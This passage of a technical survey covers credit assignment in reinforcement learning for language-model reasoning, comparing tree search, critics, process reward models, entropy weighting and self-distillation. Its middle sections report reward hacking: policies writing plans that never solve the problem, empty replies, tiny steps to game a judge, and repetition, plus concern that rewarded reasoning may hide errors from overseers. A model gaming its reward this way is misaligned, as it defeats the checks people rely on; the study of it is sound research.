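If every leaf in a tree is wrong, none of these formulas assigns any credit. Sampling more endings may find a success, but on very hard problems a few extra often aren't enough. *CATPO* (2026) proposes using critiques to repair such trees during training. *DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) searches more extensively and, if that fails, trains on a wrong solution.

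DeepSearch runs its tree search only on hard problems, typically those that the policy failed in all four trial attempts. The policy proposes several next steps from a partial solution, and the trainer adds them to a tree. The trainer then chooses which unfinished solution in the whole tree to expand next, favouring those that are further along and whose earlier steps scored well. It also stores correct solutions to problems that remain hard and reuses them in later rounds. This store of solutions resembles the archive in Go-Explore.

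A right ending scores +1 and a wrong one −1. The trainer passes this score back along the solution, giving the last steps nearly all of it and the first steps at least a tenth. A step that has led to a right answer keeps its positive score even if later endings from it fail. In the worked tree, the opening of solution 2 would keep a positive score however many more endings failed. This protects good openings, but the score no longer estimates the chance of success.

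If the search finds no correct answer, the trainer uses the wrong solution with the lowest average entropy, the one the policy wrote most confidently. Wu and colleagues argue that confident mistakes reveal systematic errors. With this choice, the final method averaged 62.95% over six benchmarks, compared with 62.09% with a random wrong solution and 61.90% with the least confident one.

However, the printed credit formula does not seem to penalise these mistakes. It subtracts the tree's average final reward from each step's score. In a tree with only wrong endings, that average is −1, and the method keeps intermediate steps' scores between −1 and 1, so no step can receive negative credit. For example, a step halfway through the chosen solution would score tanh(−0.5) = −0.46 after one pass and receive a credit of −0.46 + 1 = +0.54. The formula as printed would therefore reinforce the confident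 mistake, though the code may handle this case differently.

In DeepSearch, search alone did not improve the model. The starting model scored 61.70%, and the simplest version of the method lowered this to 60.27%. A better rule for passing scores back raised the result to 61.38%, with the final outcome as the credit for every step. Giving each step its own score raised it to 61.85%, and changes to the normalisation and the search brought it to 62.95%. Continuing ordinary DAPO training from the same starting model reached at most 62.08%.

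## Can a trained judge score the steps instead?

Branching requires sampling new continuations for every problem, and it gives no credit when every branch fails. A trained judge scores a partial solution without finishing it, which usually takes much less computation than sampling even one continuation.

A critic is a judge that predicts the value of a prefix. A process reward model scores each step, and what its score means depends on how it was trained. It can learn from human labels that mark steps as correct or incorrect, as in the public collection PRM800K, or from labels based on sampled continuations, as in *Math-Shepherd*. It can also learn from final outcomes alone. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a simple version that labels steps by whether the final answer was right. A critic normally learns from outcomes too, using solutions the policy has just generated.

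A trained judge's score is a prediction, whatever data the judge was trained on. Zhang's survey of credit assignment treats both critics and process reward models as proxies unless researchers calibrate them against real continuations.

### How a critic gives credit to tokens

PPO first computes how much the critic's prediction changes across each token. At the last token, it uses the actual reward in place of a prediction. A token's credit is its own change plus a weighted sum of all later changes:

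credit = δ₀ + λδ₁ + λ²δ₂ + …

Here δ₀ is the token's own change, δ₁ is the next token's, and λ is a setting between 0 and 1. The three steps of the earlier failed solution started from values of 0.25, 0.60 and 0.05. If each step counts as one token, λ = 0 gives credits of +0.35, −0.55 and −0.05, the same as credit by value. With λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel and each credit is the final reward minus the value before the step, which gives −0.25, −0.60 and −0.05. The good first step now gets a penalty, but errors in the critic no longer bias the update.

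Long solutions make this trade-off worse. With λ = 0.95, the final reward has a weight of about 0.00004 in the credit for a token 200 places before the end, so that credit depends almost entirely on the critic's predictions. Those predictions would have to be very precise, because the squared credits in a solution add up to at most 0.25 on average, which makes the typical credit at most 0.005 per token over 10,000 tokens. The critic in the VinePPO study was off by 0.11 on average. The critic also has to learn thousands of predictions per solution from a single right-or-wrong result.

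In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that adding a critic to their training did not improve results. However, they set λ to 1, so this is weak evidence about whether a critic can divide credit between steps.

### Progress under another policy

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step's score should measure progress, the change in the chance of success, and that a different policy should supply that chance. They call this second policy the prover. The weight of a step in the update is

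weight = policy's chance of success after the step + α × change in the prover's chance of success

where α sets how much progress counts. The policy can't usefully be its own prover, because changes in its own value give the same expected update as outcome-only training. VinePPO, which uses those changes, can therefore only make the update less noisy. A separate prover changes the direction of the update, so it can reinforce a useful step even if the policy almost always fails afterwards.

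A very strong prover is a poor choice because it succeeds from almost anywhere, even after a useless step, and a very weak one is a poor choice because it almost always fails. One way to get a prover of intermediate strength is to give the policy K attempts and count a success if any is right. If a step raises the policy's chance of success from 5% to 10% on a single attempt, it raises the chance with four attempts from 19% to 34%, a gain about three times as large. With 100 attempts, the chance rises only from 99.4% to almost 100%, which is too small a gain to be a useful signal.

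Setlur and colleagues prove that a prover helps most when it distinguishes clearly between the policy's possible steps and doesn't rank them too differently from the policy's own values. It doesn't have to be better than the policy at solving problems. In training runs with Google's Gemma models, the prover based on a 2B model worked best for both the 2B and 9B policies.

A judge was trained on sampled continuations to predict the prover's progress, so that the prover didn't have to run during policy training. Adding the judge's scores to outcome rewards raised accuracy by more than 7 points over outcome rewards alone, and matched the accuracy of outcome rewards alone in about a sixth of the training iterations. The iteration count excludes the continuations needed to train the judge. The gains continued after the policy had overtaken the prover, even though the judge stayed fixed.

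### PRIME: step scores from outcomes

PRIME, the method that Cui and colleagues propose, needs no step labels. Its judge is a second language model that starts as a copy of the policy. A frozen copy serves as the reference, and the score of each token is

score = β × ln(judge's probability of the token ÷ reference's probability)

with β = 0.05. If the reference gives a token a probability of 0.20 and the judge gives it 0.30, the score is +0.020. If the judge gives it 0.10, the score is −0.035. The token scores add up to a score for the whole solution, and training raises this total for right solutions and lowers it for wrong ones. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) had shown that a model trained in this way learns step scores as a by-product, and that adding step labels from *Math-Shepherd* brought no further improvement.

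PRIME trains both the policy and the judge on the verifier's marks for each new batch of solutions. A token's credit combines the usual comparison of final rewards with the judge's scores for that token and all later ones, minus a baseline.

Cui and colleagues found that the judge had to be updated during training. They also tried a judge trained beforehand on 500,000 extra examples. When they froze it, it was good at telling right solutions from wrong ones at first, but its accuracy fell as the policy changed. The updated judges became more accurate, and the best results came from the one that started as a plain copy of the policy.

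After 240 steps with a 7B Qwen model, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for outcome rewards alone. PRIME had scored 36.5% at step 160, so its lead depends on when training stops. In a run of 800 steps, the lead was still 3.7 points. Each PRIME step took 28% longer, but PRIME needed only 40% as many steps to reach the same training reward.

It is less clear that PRIME's scores identify the steps that matter. An outcome determines only what the token scores should add up to, and the same total can be split in many ways. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) used several judges to guide beam search, which repeatedly extends the highest-scoring partial solutions. With 100 samples per problem, a 7B policy scored 52.6% on 500 MATH problems when guided by a frozen judge of PRIME's type, and 60.7% when guided by a judge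 trained to score whole solutions. PRIME's gains may therefore come partly from something other than accurate credit for single steps.

### PURE: credit by the worst step

Reinforcement learning normally adds up all future rewards, which causes trouble when every step has a score of its own. Suppose a judge gives the four steps of a wrong solution the scores 0.8, 0.6, −0.5 and 0.3. The policy then learns to begin with three restatements of the problem, each of which scores 0.9:

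| Way of combining the scores | Original solution | With three restatements |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Minimum | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The solution is as wrong as before, but its sum has more than tripled and its average has nearly doubled. Only the minimum is unchanged. (A progress reward would also resist this trick, because restating the problem should leave the chance of success about the same.)

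*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) bases its method, PURE, on the minimum step score. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, before any baseline is subtracted, and later steps get zero. In the original solution above, the first three steps each get −0.5, whereas summing the scores would give them 1.2, 0.4 and −0.2. PURE therefore loses some of the benefit of scoring steps separately, since the two sound steps get as much blame as the mistake. In practice, it uses a smooth approximation of the minimum.

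Cheng and colleagues trained a judge on PRM800K and tested both rules on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average over five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. With worst-step credit, the judge's scores alone raised the average to 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for a verifier alone. Adding a verifier to the judge for a tenth of the 8,000 problems raised it to 53.3%.

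That last gain comes mostly from the small AMC23 benchmark. Without it, the combination leads the verifier by 0.6 points, although the lead is still about 3.5 points with each of the two other models in the study. The project's training records, *Logs of PURE*, also weaken the case against summing. When the researchers supplied answers for all 8,000 problems, training with summed scores was also stable and reached 51.2%, about the same as the 50.9% the logs list for PURE with 8,000 answers. The choice of rule seems to matter most when the verifier checks few of the answers.

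### How policies exploit step scores

*DeepSeek-R1* gives reward hacking, which means raising the reward without getting better at the task, as one reason for using no neural reward models on reasoning problems. DeepSeek had seen such models lead to reward hacking in large-scale training, and retraining them would have taken more compute and complicated the process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives two more reasons from the project's early stages: it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek did use a reward model for helpfulness on general requests, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of the final stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

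PRIME avoids the need to define steps by scoring tokens, and it retrains its judge with outcome marks that the trainer already has. PURE keeps a fixed judge, and Cheng and colleagues documented three ways in which their policies exploited it:

- With summed scores, the policy wrote high-scoring passages about how to approach the problem but never solved it.
- With a baseline that penalized solutions for having more steps, the policy put everything into one enormous step.
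- With worst-step credit and no verifier, the policy eventually wrote irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." or nothing at all.

The third exploit appeared in every run that relied on the judge alone, around training step 270 in the main one. The judge scores each step from the text up to that point, so it can't take into account that no solution follows. Worst-step credit delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it.

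Zhang and colleagues saw a different exploit when they trained policies with rewards from two ordinary step judges and no verifier. The rewards rose quickly, but the solutions became long and extremely repetitive, and accuracy on MATH problems collapsed.

### Credit up to the first error

One response is to give the judge a narrower task. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a process reward model only to find the first wrong step in a failed solution, a task that has benchmarks with clear answers. The judge is an existing 7B model, and the first step it scores below 0.8 counts as the first error.

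Of 3,000 failed solutions, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and the correct opening made up 34% of the solution on average. Liu and colleagues also had the policy continue from its own correct openings. On 8 of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME, it solved the problem from at least one opening after failing in all 32 earlier attempts. This overstates the benefit of the openings because the policy got up to 1,024 further attempts per problem, 32 from each opening.

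For training, each token in a correct solution scores 1. In a failed solution, tokens before the first error score 0.5 and the rest score 0. The trainer averages the scores within each solution, takes the mean of those averages across the group, and subtracts it from each token's score. Suppose one of four solutions is correct and each failed one goes wrong a third of the way through. The group mean is (1 + 3 × 0.167)/4 = 0.375, so tokens in the correct solution get +0.625, those before the first error in a failed solution get +0.125, and the rest get −0.375. If all four solutions fail this way, tokens before the first error get +0.33 and the rest get −0.17, so the group still contributes to the update, which it would not in GRPO.

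Even this limited use of the judge led to reward hacking. The policy learned to split its work into many tiny steps, which moved more text in front of the first error. Liu and colleagues reduced this by giving no bonus to the last part of each opening, a stretch as long as the problem statement. With that change, the method averaged 35.4%, 38.0% and 44.8% across eight benchmarks with three Qwen3 models, compared with 33.7%, 36.6% and 42.9% for GRPO. Using the same kind of judge but adding its average step score to the final reward did worse than GRPO with all three models.

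The gains are modest but consistent. The method still credits steps for being correct rather than useful, so correct opening steps get the bonus even when they don't help reach the answer.

### Conditional reward models

Zhang and colleagues change what the judge predicts. Their conditional reward model estimates h, the probability that a step makes the solution go wrong, given that everything before it was right. The probability that the whole solution is right is then the product of (1 − h) over all steps, and the reward for each step is ln(1 − h).

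For example, three steps with h = 0.05, 0.10 and 0.50 have rewards of −0.05, −0.11 and −0.69, and the solution has a 43% chance of being right. Adding a restatement with h = 0.01 lowers that chance very slightly. No step can have a positive reward, so padding never raises the total. But the formula alone does not rule out PURE's third exploit. An empty reply has few steps that could lower the total, so the judge has to mark it as wrong.

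The judge learns both from whether the final answer was right and from where the solution first went wrong. When it chose the best of 128 solutions to MATH problems, its choices were right 38.2% of the time when trained on outcomes alone, 47.6% with error positions for a tenth of the data, and 56.6% with all the error positions.

Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different rewards. The table shows single-answer accuracy averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

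| Reward | Without verifier | With verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier only | | 43.7 |
| Ordinary step judge | 36.9 | |
| PRIME | | 44.5 |
| PURE | 42.2 | 46.7 |
| Conditional reward model | 48.5 | 49.7 |

Training with the conditional model alone gave better results than training with the verifier alone, and the policy did not fall into repetition during the run. But the scores are noisy. On the 2024 AIME, the conditional model reached 43.3% alone and 33.3% with the verifier, a difference of only three problems. The judge also depends indirectly on known answers, because its training labels came from *Math-Shepherd*'s continuations, which were checked against those answers.

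### Judged steps and checked answers

Branching methods get reward only from checked answers, and their sampling errors tend to cancel over many batches. But if a trained judge overrates repetition, it does so in every batch, and training steadily pushes the policy towards repetition. This makes a judge's errors more dangerous than sampling errors of the same size.

A verifier can also reward bad text, and branching does not prevent this. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, which combined a verifier with doubled judge scores, the verifier accepted some long, highly repetitive solutions because their final answers were right. Accuracy collapsed within five updates. The judge could in principle have detected the repetition, but its training data contained no examples of it.

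### Pressure on the text of the reasoning

People who oversee a model may want to read its reasoning, but outcome rewards alone do not keep it readable. The first model in *DeepSeek-R1* wrote solutions that were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the next model, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance.

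A reward of this kind acts on the language of the text, not its content, so it can make reasoning easier to read without making it a more accurate account of how the model reached its answer. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, but its safety reward model scored both the summary and the reasoning.

Step judges influence the text much more strongly, because every passage can earn a reward. The exploits that Cheng, Liu and Zhang and their colleagues found would all make a solution harder to check: plans with no solution, a single enormous step, mistakes buried among dozens of tiny steps, and pages of repetition. Readers can easily notice these. A mistake in a passage that persuades both the judge and the reader would be much harder to detect, and a judge trained to recognize correct-looking steps would reward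 that passage.

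## Can the model's own signals supply the feedback without extra sampling?

A trained judge needs its own training data, and the policy can learn to exploit the judge's errors. Another approach keeps the verifier's score and divides it among the tokens using a signal from the policy itself. A signal such as entropy takes almost no extra compute, because the trainer already calculates the next-token probabilities of every solution for the update.

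### Rewarding uncertain successes and punishing confident failures

When Yeo and colleagues resampled from uncertain stretches of correct solutions, the policy often failed to succeed again, and when they resampled from confident stretches of wrong solutions, it usually failed again. Their method, Entropic Advantage Policy Optimization (EAPO), therefore gives uncertain tokens more of the reward in correct solutions and confident tokens more of the penalty in wrong ones.

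The trainer turns each token's entropy into a score h, which is 0 up to the 10th percentile of the current batch, 1 from the 90th percentile upwards, and rises linearly in between. A token's raw weight is 4^h if its solution has a positive advantage and 4^(−h) if the advantage is negative. The trainer divides this by the average raw weight in the solution, then multiplies the result by GRPO's advantage to get the token's credit. The average credit in a solution therefore still equals GRPO's advantage.

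Take a solution of only two tokens, one confident (h = 0) and one uncertain (h = 1). With the advantages of +1.73 and −0.58 from the earlier group of eight, the credits are:

| Token | Weight if right | Credit if right | Weight if wrong | Credit if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.4 | +0.69 | 1.6 | −0.92 |
| Uncertain | 1.6 | +2.77 | 0.4 | −0.23 |

In real solutions, however, most tokens are confident. If nine tokens in ten have h = 0 and the tenth has h = 1, their weights in a wrong solution are 1.08 and 0.27. The penalty rises by only 8% on confident tokens but falls by 73% on uncertain ones. In wrong solutions, EAPO therefore mainly reduces the penalty on uncertain tokens.

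A penalty takes probability away from the sampled token, and the alternatives that were already likely gain the most. Yeo and colleagues prove that, in a single update, a larger penalty never spreads probability more evenly among the alternatives. Heavy penalties at uncertain positions can therefore keep the model from trying less likely continuations. But EAPO's weights are always positive, so they can change the size of the penalty on a sound step in a failed solution but can't remove it.

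Yeo and colleagues also ran two methods that favour uncertain tokens in both right and wrong solutions. EntropyAdv adds an entropy bonus to every token's advantage, and HAPO gives uncertain tokens more weight. The table shows single-answer accuracy in percent, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before RL | GRPO | EntropyAdv | HAPO | EAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 18.7 | 24.5 | 25.4 | 24.0 | 31.0 |
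| Qwen3-8B-Base | 23.8 | 26.8 | 27.3 | 26.8 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.3 | 70.4 | 71.3 | 70.8 | 72.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO | 71.5 | 73.3 | 73.1 | 72.3 | 74.3 |

EAPO beat GRPO by 6.5 and 7.2 points with the two base models, but only by 2.0 and 1.0 points with the two models that had already learned to reason at length. The lead was smaller partly because these last two models could answer about 95% of the AMC23 problems before further training, which left little room to improve. But they had more room on the three AIME sets, and EAPO's lead there was still only 0.8 to 3.1 points.

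Weighting tokens differently in right and wrong solutions seems to matter more than using entropy. In runs with Qwen3-4B-Base that changed only the direction of the weights, uniform credit scored 24.5%. Favouring uncertain tokens in both right and wrong solutions scored 25.4%. Favouring them only in right solutions scored 26.7%, and only shifting the penalty in wrong solutions to confident tokens scored 26.1%. Combining these last two changes scored 31.0%, a gain of 6.5 points over uniform credit, although their separate gains add up to only 3.8. Yeo and colleagues don't explain why the two changes reinforce each other so strongly.

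Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Entropy*, object that very different sets of probabilities can have the same entropy. Their method compares the next-token probabilities at each position with the average over the solution and updates only the 10% of tokens that differ most, whether the solution is right or wrong. Across three Qwen2.5 models, it beat GRPO by an average of 4.4 points in pass@4. However, a confident prediction of a rare symbol also differs greatly from the average, so the method doesn't select only positions where several next tokens were plausible.

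### The margin between the two likeliest tokens

Entropy also depends on the many unlikely tokens at each position. Suppose the policy gives one token a probability of 0.7 and spreads the other 0.3 evenly over 300 tokens. The entropy is 2.3 nats, more than three times that of an even choice between two tokens, even though one token is far more likely than any other.

*Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the gap between the two highest probabilities instead of entropy. A gap of 0.3 or less scores 1, a gap of 0.9 or more scores 0, and the score falls linearly in between. The example with one favourite scores 0.33 and the even choice scores 1. Because the thresholds are fixed, a token's score does not depend on the rest of the batch, unlike its entropy score in EAPO. The scores then enter EAPO's formula unchanged.

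The method raised average accuracy on the same six benchmarks from 29.4% to 36.0% with MiniCPM5-2B-Base and from 23.0% to 27.8% with Qwen3-4B-Base. It beat GRPO in all eight pairs of runs, five with the first model and three with the second. The repeats are valuable because GRPO's accuracy with MiniCPM ranged from 24.7% to 34.7% depending on which 2,048 problems it trained on. Many studies of credit assignment report only a single pair of runs, and a gain of a few points from one pair could easily come from such variation.

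These results support EAPO's weighting formula, since a second team obtained a similar gain with a different measure of uncertainty. They don't show that margins work better than entropy, because Liu and colleagues compared their method only with GRPO. Models trained with their method also wrote answers two to three times as long as those trained with GRPO, so we can't tell from these experiments how much of the gain came from longer answers and how much from better credit assignment.

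### How likely the right answer has become

Neither entropy nor the margin depends on the correct answer, but the trainer knows that answer and can measure how likely the policy is to give it at each stage of a solution. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO-VPS*, cut each solution into segments with about four highly uncertain tokens each. The trainer appends the known answer after every segment and computes the probability that the policy gives it. The credit of a segment is

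credit = (reward − group mean) + 1.2 × change in the answer's probability

If a quarter of the solutions in the group are right, every segment of a failed solution starts from −0.25. If one segment raises the probability of the right answer from 0.10 to 0.50, its credit is −0.25 + 1.2 × 0.40 = +0.23. Unlike EAPO, this formula can reward a good step in a failed solution. It also gives credit when every solution in the group fails, since the second term doesn't depend on the other solutions.

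The signal in GRPO-VPS can miss progress that shows only after further reasoning, as can the answer probe in *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind*. That probe is used only to choose where to fork, whereas a misleading score in GRPO-VPS changes what the policy learns.

Averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 43.6% with GRPO-VPS and 41.0% with GRPO, while the 7B model scored 52.3% and 51.2%. Most of the smaller model's gain comes from the 40 problems of AMC23, and without them the gain is 0.7 points. On MATH, adding the probability changes to the verifier raised the smaller model's score from 68.8% to 72.0%, but training on the probability changes alone reached only 50.1%.

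Wang and colleagues also compared the sign of the probability change with the human step labels in PRM800K. The agreement had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, between 0.75 and 0.80 for models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. A rule that calls every step correct would score higher, at 0.86, if the F1 score refers to correct steps and three quarters of the steps are correct.

Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *RREDCoT*, try to account for reasoning that the policy has yet to do. Their credit is the change in the answer's probability plus a second term, the change in the probability that the policy would continue with a known reference solution. This credit agreed relatively well with sampled continuations, especially towards the end of a solution, where one would expect agreement because little reasoning remains before the answer. The second term misses progress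 towards a valid solution that differs from the reference.

With Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and solutions of up to 25,000 tokens, RREDCoT scored higher than GRPO on the 2024 AIME (90.8% versus 85.0%) and the 2026 AIME (47.5% versus 44.2%), but lower on the 2025 AIME (58.3% versus 60.0%). These differences may not come only from credit assignment, because GRPO used a verifier while RREDCoT apparently took its reward from the answer's probability. RREDCoT also needed 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as training without redistribution, even though it samples no continuations.

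### Re-scoring a solution with hindsight

In self-distillation, the policy first writes a solution. The trainer then adds information to the input, such as the answer, a reference solution or an error message, and has the same model recompute the probability of each token in the solution. If the extra information raises a token's probability from 0.20 to 0.30, the ratio of the new probability to the old is 1.5. This requires one more pass over the text but no new sampling.

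*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) gives an example from programming. The task required elements to stay in order, but the model had used a Python set, which doesn't preserve order. With the feedback added to the input, the probabilities of a few tokens fell sharply, and the model favoured a dictionary, which does preserve order. The probabilities of most other tokens barely changed.

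The simplest way to use the ratio is to train the policy to match the probabilities of the informed model. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin et al., 2026) found that accuracy then peaked within 10 to 20 steps and declined. The policy also began to refer to a "reference solution" that was not in its input. The paper also proves that the training loss can't fall below the amount of information that the hidden solution carries about the next token. Further training then teaches the policy to guess what the hidden solution contains.

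Their remedy, RLSD, uses the verifier's result to determine whether a solution is rewarded or penalized, and uses the ratio only to adjust how strongly each token counts. Tokens that became more likely get more credit in a correct solution, and tokens that became less likely get more of the penalty in an incorrect one. The trainer limits the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2 and at first gives it half the weight, with GRPO's uniform credit getting the other half. The token whose probability rose from 0.20 to 0.30 would therefore get 1.1 times the usual credit in a correct solution and 0.9 times the usual penalty in an incorrect one.

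RLSD averaged 56.2% on five benchmarks that combine images and text, compared with 53.9% for GRPO and 52.5% for plain self-distillation. It is hard to see how the re-scoring caused this gain, because with the reported settings no token's credit differs from GRPO's by more than 10%, and the difference shrinks to zero over the first 50 of 200 steps. Small early changes can affect a whole training run, but ordinary variation between runs could explain the 2.3-point gain over GRPO just as well.

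Other results also leave the value of hindsight uncertain. In *MulFeRL*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the method from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* on Qwen2.5-7B-Base. It averaged 38.8% over eight benchmarks, slightly below GRPO's 39.6%. Yeo and colleagues tested RLRT, which reverses the signal in correct solutions by reinforcing tokens the model found more likely without the extra information. RLRT beat GRPO by 2.7 and 6.3 points with the two base models. RLSD and RLRT favour opposite tokens in correct solutions, yet gains over GRPO are reported for both, though on different models and tasks.

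The type of information also matters. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) found that comments on individual steps lowered the probabilities of wrong steps and raised those of correct ones. A complete reference solution lowered the probabilities even in fully correct solutions because its notation or approach differed from theirs, so the ratio penalized differences in style as well as mistakes.

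*Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* (2026), a Salesforce study, identifies the underlying problem, which is that the ratio measures how a prediction changes with the input, while credit should measure how the outcome changes with the token. The study recommends checking whether the scores track success. On biology questions, correct solutions scored higher than incorrect ones in 81% to 92% of pairs, and training with Qwen3-8B improved accuracy on new questions by 27% to 28%. Because this check covers whole solutions, it doesn't show that the scores pick out the right tokens.

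### Writing a better step

Lowering the probability of a wrong step doesn't specify what the policy should write instead. In *InT* (2026), Yang, Bai and colleagues have the model compare its failed solution with a reference solution, find the first wrong step and write a replacement, typically under 200 tokens long. They discard replacements that contain the final answer.

They tested this on 334 olympiad-level problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 had failed in all of 128 attempts. For each problem, they sampled 32 solutions from several starting points:

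| Starting point | Right solutions | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 0.098% | 40 |
| Just before the first wrong step | 0.073% | 31 |
| After the wrong step | 0.071% | 29 |
| After a replacement written without the reference | 0.171% | 47 |
| After a replacement written with the reference | 1.56% | 80 |

On these problems, removing the mistake and trying again worked no better than leaving it in. Methods that reset to a self-located error, such as SRPO, may also fail to help in such cases, because the policy may almost never find the better step by itself. The replacement made success about 22 times as likely, but most of that effect depended on the reference solution. The model was good at comparing its work with a correct solution but much worse at finding and repairing the mistake without one.

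The policy first learns to imitate the opening of the failed solution followed by the replacement step, and then goes through ordinary outcome-only reinforcement learning. Before the second stage, the policy solved 202 of 235 problems at least once, but only 111 if it had also been trained to imitate the rest of the solution. Yang and colleagues think that copying whole solutions leaves less room for exploration later.

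The reported average score after both stages is 33.7%, compared with 28.3% for reinforcement learning alone. That average includes the training problems. On the four test sets alone, the scores are 34.9% and 32.0%, so the lead shrinks from 5.5 to 3.0 points. Two of these sets are scored on single answers and two on pass@8. Imitating the reference solutions directly before reinforcement learning gave 21.2%, below the untrained model's 25.1%.

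InT also requires extra sampling. It sampled 32 continuations from each replacement and kept only the replacements with at least one successful continuation, which left 1,076 of about 4,500 problems. InT does this once, before reinforcement learning starts, whereas VinePPO samples continuations throughout training.

### Tested effects and proxies

Yang and colleagues used those continuations to compare outcomes when InT replaced a step and the text before it stayed the same. This is a different kind of evidence from an entropy score, which is a proxy that may correlate with a step's effect but doesn't measure it. Zhang distinguishes four tiers of evidence for claims about credit, and the table pairs each with an example from the methods above.

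| Tier | Basis of the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restored-interventional | Restoring the same state, changing the step and comparing real outcomes | InT's test of replacement steps, if re-feeding the text restores the state closely enough |
| Observational-causal | Comparing existing solutions in which both choices occur and nothing else that affects success influenced the choice | Separately sampled solutions with the same opening, as in TEMPO |
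| Model-relative counterfactual | A model's estimate of what would have happened after another choice | A critic's prediction for a step the policy did not take |
| Predictive or proxy | A signal that may be related to the effect | Entropy, the margin or a self-distillation ratio |

According to Zhang, a method can be useful at any tier, but claims about it must not exceed the evidence. For example, EAPO may well improve training, but higher accuracy wouldn't show that its high-weight tokens caused the right answers. The weights could instead help by keeping more alternatives open, which is how Yeo and colleagues explain part of the effect.

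Ielanskyi and colleagues compared a proxy with sampled outcomes, which strengthens the case for the proxy. Wang and colleagues used human labels, which are a weaker check because a step can be correct without being useful.

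## Does intermediate feedback make training more stable?

Zheng and colleagues present FR3E, which branches at uncertain tokens, as a way to stabilize training as well as raise accuracy. But "stable" can mean at least four things:

- The policy keeps some entropy, so it goes on trying different solutions.
- The policy stays close to the starting model. The usual measure of this drift is the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every token the same probability and grows as they move apart.
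- Accuracy doesn't swing from one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) to the next.
- Runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices, give similar results.

A policy that learned nothing would pass all four tests, so stability is only worth having if accuracy also rises.

### Entropy collapse

In many RLVR runs, entropy drops sharply early and stays low, which researchers call entropy collapse. The policy then generates nearly the same solution every time, so more groups of samples are entirely correct or entirely incorrect, and these groups contribute nothing to the update.

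Some loss of entropy is part of learning. In the earlier example, the policy was equally likely to take step A or the worse step B. Learning to take A 95% of the time lowers the entropy of that choice from 0.69 to 0.20 nats, and any method that assigns credit correctly will have this effect.

Uniform credit can also reduce entropy where the choice doesn't matter. Suppose the policy is equally likely to use either of two words, and both work equally well. In any one batch, one word will happen to appear in more of the right solutions, and GRPO will make it more likely. Any move away from an even split lowers the entropy, and the move tends to last because the policy samples the other word less often, which gives that word fewer chances to be rewarded. Credit based on exact values would be zero for both words and leave the split unchanged, although credit estimated from a few sampled continuations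 would still contain some of this noise.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2025) also attributes entropy collapse partly to treating all tokens alike. It builds on an earlier finding that the change in entropy depends on the covariance between the tokens' probabilities and the changes in their scores, so entropy falls when the tokens that were already likely gain the most. In the paper's experiments, entropy collapsed under plain GRPO. When entropy was rewarded directly, it exploded and the policy became unstable.

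Their remedy uses no feedback on steps. They train first on problems where the model's sampled answers agree, then progress to problems where the answers vary widely. They also apply a KL penalty to confident tokens and make it heavier where the covariance is high. They report that this prevents the collapse and beats other entropy-based methods on six benchmarks, so a trainer can preserve entropy without intermediate feedback.

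### FR3E's curves

Entropy fell sharply at the start of training in all of Zheng and colleagues' runs. With Qwen2.5-7B and 32B, it then stayed slightly higher under FR3E than under the GRPO++ baseline. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it gradually rose late in training under FR3E but settled at a low level under GRPO++. Both methods use clip-higher, so it can't explain the difference.

But higher entropy did not reliably bring higher accuracy. The difference in entropy was most striking with Math-7B, where FR3E had its smallest average gain and no gain on the 2024 AIME. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that entropy may not be the only factor in performance. Teng and colleagues found no clear link between entropy and performance. In their 500-step runs, entropy fell under most methods, including their own, but not under DAPO. Their method still averaged 42.5% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 39.5%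 for DAPO.

Zheng and colleagues also cite as evidence that FR3E's average advantage stays closer to zero than the baseline's. They take this as a sign that the policy has moved little from the one that generated the training solutions. But the siblings' advantages at each fork always add up to zero, whichever policy generated the solutions, so their average can't be used to detect drift.

GRPO++ also centres its advantages within each group, so its larger fluctuations need another explanation. Some of them probably come from differences in the length of solutions and the scale of advantages. Suppose two of eight solutions are right and have 1,000 tokens each, while the six wrong ones have 2,000 each. GRPO's advantage averaged over tokens is then −0.25. FR3E's formula leaves out the division by the standard deviation, and without it the average is only −0.11. FR3E's curve would therefore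 look flatter even if training were no steadier.

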